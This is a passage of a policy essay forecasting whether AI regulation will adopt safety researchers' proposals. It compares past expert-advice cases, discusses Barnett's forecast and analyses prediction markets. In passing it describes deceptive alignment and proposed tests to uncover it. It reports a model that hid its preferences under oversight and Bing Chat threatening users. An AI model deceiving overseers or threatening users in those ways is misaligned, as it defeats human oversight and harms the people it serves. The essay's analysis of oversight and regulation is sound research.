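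Defenders of strict regulation reply that nuclear power is safe partly because the rules are strict, so its safety record can't show that they were unnecessary. Deaths are also an incomplete measure of harm, since the Fukushima accident in 2011 forced more than 150,000 people from their homes. The Japanese parliament's investigation blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, so the accident is not an example of overly strict regulation.

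Defenders also doubt that regulation is the main reason nuclear plants are expensive. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues found that indirect expenses such as supervising workers accounted for over half of the rise in American costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings.

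The critics are probably right that some rules cost more than they were worth, but it is hard to tell how many plants would exist without them. Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 65% of American scientists favoured building more nuclear plants, compared with 45% of the public. Economists agree far more widely on carbon prices, and scientists can support more plants without supporting looser rules.

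### What helped experts, and what AI has in common

Four cases can't show how often expert advice becomes policy, particularly because people remember them for having gone unusually well or badly. The research has a similar weakness. Cross (2013) notes in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most of it has focused narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases. The cases are more useful for showing which conditions affect whether advice becomes policy.

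| Case | Did experts agree on the remedy? | Who paid? | Could one country gain by acting alone? | How close was policy to the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes | A few chemical companies and their customers | Yes, at least the United States | Close, after 16 years |
| Carbon price | Yes, almost all economists | Nearly everyone who buys fuel | Very little | Far below it |
| Recombinant DNA | Mostly | The scientists themselves | Yes | Very close |
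| Nuclear power | Partly | Power companies and their customers | Yes | Stricter than many experts wanted |
| Frontier AI | On testing and reporting, but not on licences or a pause | A few developers, and users if models are delayed | Partly | From 0 out of 20 in Britain to 16 in the EU |

Agreement among experts helps, but carbon pricing shows that it isn't enough. Safety researchers agree about as strongly on risk assessment and audits as economists do on carbon pricing. But the researchers only partly fit Haas's definition of an epistemic community, because they share a wish to prevent catastrophe but disagree about how likely one is and what passing a safety test proves. Many also work for the companies that the rules would cover, so politicians find it harder to treat them as disinterested.

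The milder AI rules that safety researchers favour look closer in cost to ozone rules than to carbon rules. Only a few companies train frontier models, an audit costs little compared with training one, and no voter would notice the expense the way drivers notice a fuel tax. Limits on development are less like the ozone rules. DuPont could sell replacements for CFCs, but a company that has to stop at a certain level of capability has no substitute to sell, and its customers, investors and government may all object.

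A country that acts alone to make its own developers safer protects its people from those developers' accidents. The United States has unusual influence because so many of the leading companies are American, much as it had with DuPont. But a country acting alone can't protect itself from a model trained elsewhere, so a pause is more like a carbon price than like a duty to report incidents.

AI has also had a shock, the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Haas would expect politicians to seek advice after such an event, but that advice does not have to come from safety researchers. After a scare over Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the American government turned to export controls, a tool that national security officials already had.

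The biologists' greatest advantage was that the NIH paid for their research and so could enforce the Asilomar rules. Safety researchers lack this advantage because frontier AI developers raise their money privately. Governments could attach conditions to the AI they buy, but a company that can raise billions from investors might give up the contracts instead. Most of what safety researchers want therefore requires legislation.

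The city study suggests that legislation will be easier where something already exists to amend. Illinois took California's disclosure law and added an audit, much as a city might change the wording of a letter it already sends. But a federal power to halt models would need a new office, staff and procedures, and a treaty would need inspectors in several countries. Those proposals are more like the 52 new messages, most of which the cities never sent again. The comparison is loose, since city departments were changing their own routines and legislators are changing those of companies.

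## Forecasting whether regulation will follow safety researchers

Before 2035, at least one American state will probably require some developers to test their most powerful models for deception. A federal rule with a minimum standard that officials can enforce is less likely than not. Forecasts of AI regulation often differ this much simply because people count different things as regulation.

### Barnett's argument

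Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, a group that studies AI trends, made an optimistic forecast in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), two days after Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI. He argued that many people who worried about AI had wrongly assumed that society would ignore the danger until it was too late. Governments were already holding summits and hearings, although AI was still fairly harmless and had little effect on the economy. He expected much stronger reactions later.

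His argument has three premises:

- Society will notice the risk, because AI's capabilities will grow visibly over years and people naturally care about surviving.
- Rules will become stricter and broader as capabilities grow and evidence of danger builds up.
- Governments will adopt roughly the rules that mainstream safety researchers would choose if they were in charge.

Barnett gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt, before 2035, safety regulations with "sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models". His range rises to 75–94% if transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) arrives by then. Under such rules, developers might have to test a model in a simulation, question it after altering its weights to make it act "drunk", or have a second model check its answers for lies. They might also examine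 its inner workings for hidden motives, or make many slightly different copies in the hope that an honest one would expose the rest.

He didn't claim that these tests would catch every deceptive model, so his forecast could come true even if the tests fail. He expected regulators to adjust if deception proved harder to detect than they had thought.

Barnett thought regulation was coming anyway, so he wanted safety researchers to campaign less for it in public and work harder on designing it well. Ulrik Horn replied that politicians might be paying attention because safety groups had spent years working on the subject. Another commenter objected that forecasting what will happen is different from forecasting what would happen without campaigners. Barnett answered that campaigners will almost certainly carry on, so there is little value in forecasting a world without them. That is a good reason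 for his wording, but a forecast that assumes the campaigns will continue can't show that they are unnecessary.

### Has society noticed?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that society would not react in time. A fire alarm lets people leave a building without looking foolish. He cited research in which students who were alone in a room with signs of a fire acted 75% of the time. People in a group are slower to act because they worry that others don't see a danger. Yudkowsky predicted that no event would make it common knowledge that the time had come to act on AGI. People would therefore do nothing "until it's too late to help much, in the best case", as MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes him.

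The philosopher Stefan Schubert thought pessimists were wrongly assuming that people will do nothing about a disaster they can see coming, a general mistake he named "sleepwalk bias" in 2016. In 2022 the safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn wrote a story in which someone uses AI to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. Schubert found this implausible. He replied that people understand oil spills but would be much more frightened by harm from a new technology that they don't understand and that grows more powerful every year.

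The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 supports Schubert's view, because it led to official inquiries and a lawsuit even though nobody died. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) said that such problems had gone "from theoretical to urgent in a matter of weeks". In November, more than two dozen US House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to investigate the causes of future incidents and advise Congress on how to respond.

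Yudkowsky was wrong to expect that people would still feel foolish for raising the alarm. Even Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, said in June that Congress "must address catastrophic risk without ceding ground to China", according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*. But Yudkowsky has so far been right that people wouldn't agree it was time to act. Legislators accept that the danger is worth discussing but disagree about whether it justifies binding rules.

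The premise also depends on AI improving gradually. Yudkowsky imagined a small team building a dangerous system in a basement, which looks unlikely now that training a frontier model costs so much. AI could still improve suddenly if AI systems take over most AI research. Society might then notice the risk but have too little time to legislate.

### Do rules tighten as the evidence grows?

Since 2023, rules have loosened as well as tightened. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he took office in January 2025, even though models had become more capable since Biden signed it and the evidence of danger hadn't weakened. One commenter had warned Barnett in 2023 that the trend towards regulation might stall or reverse.

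Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* predicted that Trump would probably restore some of the order. He partly did so in June 2026, when he signed an order inviting companies to submit new models for government review. His officials had once mocked the idea, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that more powerful models had "spooked some federal officials". Officials who disliked regulation changed their minds when they saw what the technology could do, which is close to what Barnett predicted.

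Trump officials changed their minds only slightly. The White House postponed a signing ceremony for its executive order on AI, planned for 21 May, because it feared the order would hurt American competitiveness, and then cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes that the final text rules out any licence or approval requirement. In the spring, Trump officials had also pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety bills.

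Harrison Durland had anticipated this in his reply to Barnett. He worried that governments would delay action, weaken it or direct it at lesser risks, and asked for case studies of how often political talk leads to real measures.

More capable AI can also strengthen the case against regulation, because a government may become more afraid of falling behind a rival as AI grows more powerful. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), begins by linking American leadership in AI to national and economic security. Barnett's premise depends on fear of the technology growing faster than fear of falling behind, and it isn't obvious that it will.

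Some rules have tightened as he expected. Illinois's law adds an audit to what California's requires, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers. Dean Ball, who co-wrote Trump's AI Action Plan and takes the threat of AI-assisted bioweapons seriously, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". If governments usually behave this way, rules will keep tightening after incidents, and safety researchers' warnings will matter most when legislators need a proposal quickly.

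### Would governments choose what researchers would choose?

Barnett asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, which policies he still didn't expect governments to adopt. Habryka mentioned "Any kind of eval system that's robust to deceptive alignment." A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training and testing but has other aims that it would pursue given the chance.

Both men could be right, because Barnett forecast "sensible" requirements and Habryka doubted that governments would adopt "robust" ones. A law could require every test on Barnett's list, and a capable model could still pass them all. One trader bet that Barnett's forecast would come true but expected deceptive alignment to remain mostly unsolved in 2035. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that researchers are still deciding how to check whether lie detectors for AI work.

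Barnett expected researchers to build deceptive models on purpose to show how hard deception is to detect, and expected regulators to respond. MIT AI Alignment has now produced evidence of this general kind, demonstrating a model that hid its preferences when it noticed human oversight, and called for mandatory outside audits. But regulation has hardly changed in response, and neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice prescribes the tests on Barnett's list.

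Barnett's prediction about the broader demands has been more accurate in Europe than in America, where state laws mostly require disclosure. It is also unclear which experts governments would follow on the contested demands. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which both employ safety researchers, published rival proposals for testing frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal couldn't block a release, whereas Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse one if the model failed.

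Legislators who want to follow safety researchers may not know how. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that legislatures struggle to turn their aims into technical requirements quickly, and that letting industry write the standards would leave decisions about values to people whom voters can't remove. In *Scaling AI Regulation*, a lawyer who works on AI governance complains that regulators ask for proof that a model won't be misused, which nobody knows how to provide. The essay also says that the EU's AI Act mostly requires documents, a criticism that fits the Act better than the more detailed Code of Practice.

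Barnett's own example of what can go wrong is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed with strong support from both parties in 1998, when the internet was new. The act made it illegal to break a digital lock, such as the copy protection on a film, even for people who did not go on to infringe copyright. Some critics say this discouraged research on cryptography and left computer systems less secure.

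Congress could easily repeat the mistake with AI. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would prohibit software designed to bypass safety controls, but outside testers may need it to find weaknesses before criminals do. Without an exemption, the law could punish people for research that safety researchers want to protect. Barnett worried more about hasty, badly designed rules like this than about governments doing nothing.

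### How much proof should a rule need?

Even if rules follow evidence, people disagree about how much is enough. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Such caution is reasonable, since a mistaken ban could deprive people of useful technology.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence can delay action indefinitely. If only a catastrophe counts as proof that one is possible, the proof will come too late to prevent it. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth, and those successes helped engineers discount warnings.

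The available evidence is also incomplete in ways that favour companies. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on why. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more proof with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which paid for biased science and then argued that the evidence was too uncertain to act on. They add that the article didn't disclose five of its seventeen authors' ties to AI companies or other technology firms.

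The paper should have disclosed those ties, but the omission doesn't make its argument wrong. The tobacco comparison is also selective, because people remember warnings that proved correct better than those experts later judged exaggerated, such as early fears about recombinant DNA.

In their best argument, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. An incident reporting law is process regulation, and a lack of evidence is a reason to pass one because it produces the evidence that legislators need before deciding on a ban.

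This mostly resolves the dispute over the ten demands. It is reasonable to ask for strong evidence before imposing a licence or a pause, but not before requiring companies to report incidents. Bommasani and his co-authors also wanted incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues point out that they didn't say what regulators should do about either. *Radical Optionality* takes a middle position and argues that governments should start building the capacity to oversee AI now because this will take years. Legislators who accept any of these arguments will probably adopt reporting and testing rules well before they limit development.

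### What voters want

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in. The institute sponsored the poll, recruited respondents from opt-in online panels, and gives a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points.

| Question put to voters | Answer |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation? | Standards 78%, no regulation 8% |
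| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI? | Standards 66%, ban 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation? | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
| Required government review of the most capable models, or voluntary review? | Required 65%, voluntary 22% |
| Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show control? | Agree 82%, disagree 8% |
| Should the federal government bar states from regulating AI? | 16% chose this, from three options |

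The wording strongly affected the results. The standards option mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the no-regulation option put all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Few people would choose the no-regulation option as worded. Support for federal oversight varied from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question.

The survey described a temporary ban that would last until research showed that more powerful systems were safe. Only 21% preferred it to mandatory standards, yet 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it. The two policies differ, since AI could improve on today's systems without becoming smarter than people. But the agree-or-disagree question also offered no alternative, and people often agree with statements that sound sensible. Both sides of the debate over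 a pause could therefore cite this poll.

Polls also don't measure how much voters would give up for what they say they want. Sceptics in one online discussion noted that the public tolerates online gambling and addictive short videos, and predicted that an AI-driven boom would make people lose interest in restricting AI. Others replied that voters have often blocked profitable things they disliked, such as new housing and nuclear power.

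The November 2026 elections are stronger evidence that AI matters to voters. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of respondents said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But the question combined two issues, and a voter angry about a local data centre may have no opinion on testing models for deception.

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every Democrat voted together, they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Until Trump leaves office in January 2029, a binding federal law will need either his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Republicans might supply those votes, since almost all of their senators voted in 2025 to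 protect state AI laws.

Congress will also have other technology issues to deal with. Besides AI companies' disclosure of incidents, Democrats plan to investigate chip exports, government surveillance and a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI that would take work away from them. States may move faster, because Democrats gained full control of six more state governments.

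### Writing a forecast that events can settle

To test a forecast about regulation, people need to agree on which policy it covers, which government has to adopt it, by when, and what counts as adoption. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* requires the legislation to contain binding provisions, such as mandatory standards or enforcement powers, that explicitly mention AI.

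Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, hosts two similar questions about 2026 with different criteria. *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* counts any federal law or executive order that imposes at least one new safety requirement on companies because of their models' general capabilities. *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* (2026) counts only statutes and final agency rules for the most capable models, and excludes executive orders, state laws and directives like the one against Fable 5.

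One automated trader on the broader question raised its estimate from 12% to 45% in May, after the White House said it was studying an order to vet new models. The trader assumed the order would impose requirements, but the one Trump signed in June was voluntary, so the increase was too large.

A question matching Barnett's forecast stood at 82% in February 2026, according to a list on the page for Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, which resolved to "no". Manifold's *Will the US implement testing and evaluation requirements for frontier AI models* also stood at 82%, but with only a handful of traders. Probabilities for similar policies were lower on Metaculus, which combines forecasters' estimates. Its *Will global-catastrophic-risk-focused evaluation of certain AI systems by accredited bodies become mandatory* stood at 45% in June 2026. The table compares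 these with other questions listed on the same pages.

| Event in the United States | Site and date | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Regulations with ways to uncover deception, before 2035 | Manifold, February 2026 | 82% |
| Required safety tests and independent audits, by 2028 | Manifold, December 2025 | 82% |
| A licence to develop frontier models, by 2028 | Manifold, February 2026 | 49% |
| Mandatory tests for catastrophic risk by accredited bodies, before 2035 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 45% |
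| Federal mandate for safety checks on AI models, before 20 January 2029 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 35% |
| Government veto over releasing frontier models, by 2028 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 30% |
| An AI treaty with China, by 2035 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 36% |

These estimates are inconsistent. A policy requiring both tests and independent audits by 2028 would normally also count as a mandate for safety checks before 2029, yet it is rated more than twice as likely. The Metaculus figure for safety checks deserves more weight because 167 people contributed to it. It has shown no clear trend. It was 35% in August 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will community prediction rise for AI safety checks mandated* (2025), and 25% that November, according to Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025), before returning to 35%. All these estimates predate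 the Hugging Face break-in and the elections.

Enforcement needs a separate forecasting question from adoption. Someone who predicted in 2023 that Europe would regulate frontier models was right about adoption, but that is little evidence of how firmly the Commission will enforce its rules.

### A worked forecast

A stricter version of Barnett's question is whether, before 1 January 2035, a federal statute or final agency rule will require developers of the most capable models to test them for deception, to a minimum standard set by someone outside the company.

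American cities kept 27% of tested ideas, and that can serve as a starting rate. This rate is easiest to adjust as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 27% chance gives odds of 27/73, or 0.37. Each adjustment below multiplies the odds by a number chosen by judgement, and someone else could reasonably choose a different one.

| Step | Multiplier | Odds | Chance |
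|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate from the city study | None | 0.37 | 27% |
| The rule needs a new office and faces opposition from industry | 0.4 | 0.15 | 13% |
| Eight years remain, with two presidential elections | 2.5 | 0.37 | 27% |
| The incidents and elections of 2026 have made AI a political issue | 2 | 0.74 | 43% |
| The rule has to cover deception and set an outside minimum | 0.7 | 0.52 | 34% |

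The resulting probability is about one in three. It would be 48% if the multipliers for time and for the events of 2026 were both 3, and 24% if they were 2 and 1.5. The starting rate is also doubtful, because passing a law is only loosely comparable to changing a city's letters.

Barnett's wording is easier to satisfy. It doesn't need the final adjustment, so the chance of a federal rule stays at 43%. His forecast also covers regulations adopted "in the United States", which could include state laws. If there is a 40% chance that at least one state would act if the federal government didn't, that adds 40% of the remaining 57%, or 23 percentage points, for a total of about 66%. This is within Barnett's range, even though the same view of American politics gives 34% for the strict question.

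Suppose that if the strict federal rule passes, there is a 60% chance that officials will check at least one company's deception tests within two years. The chance that the rule passes and is enforced in this way is then about 20%.

New events should change these numbers. If Congress passed a law like the FRONTIER Act in 2027, an office would already exist that could add deception tests to its requirements. Most of the reduction for needing a new office and facing industry opposition would then no longer apply, and the chance of the strict rule would rise from 34% to as much as 56%.
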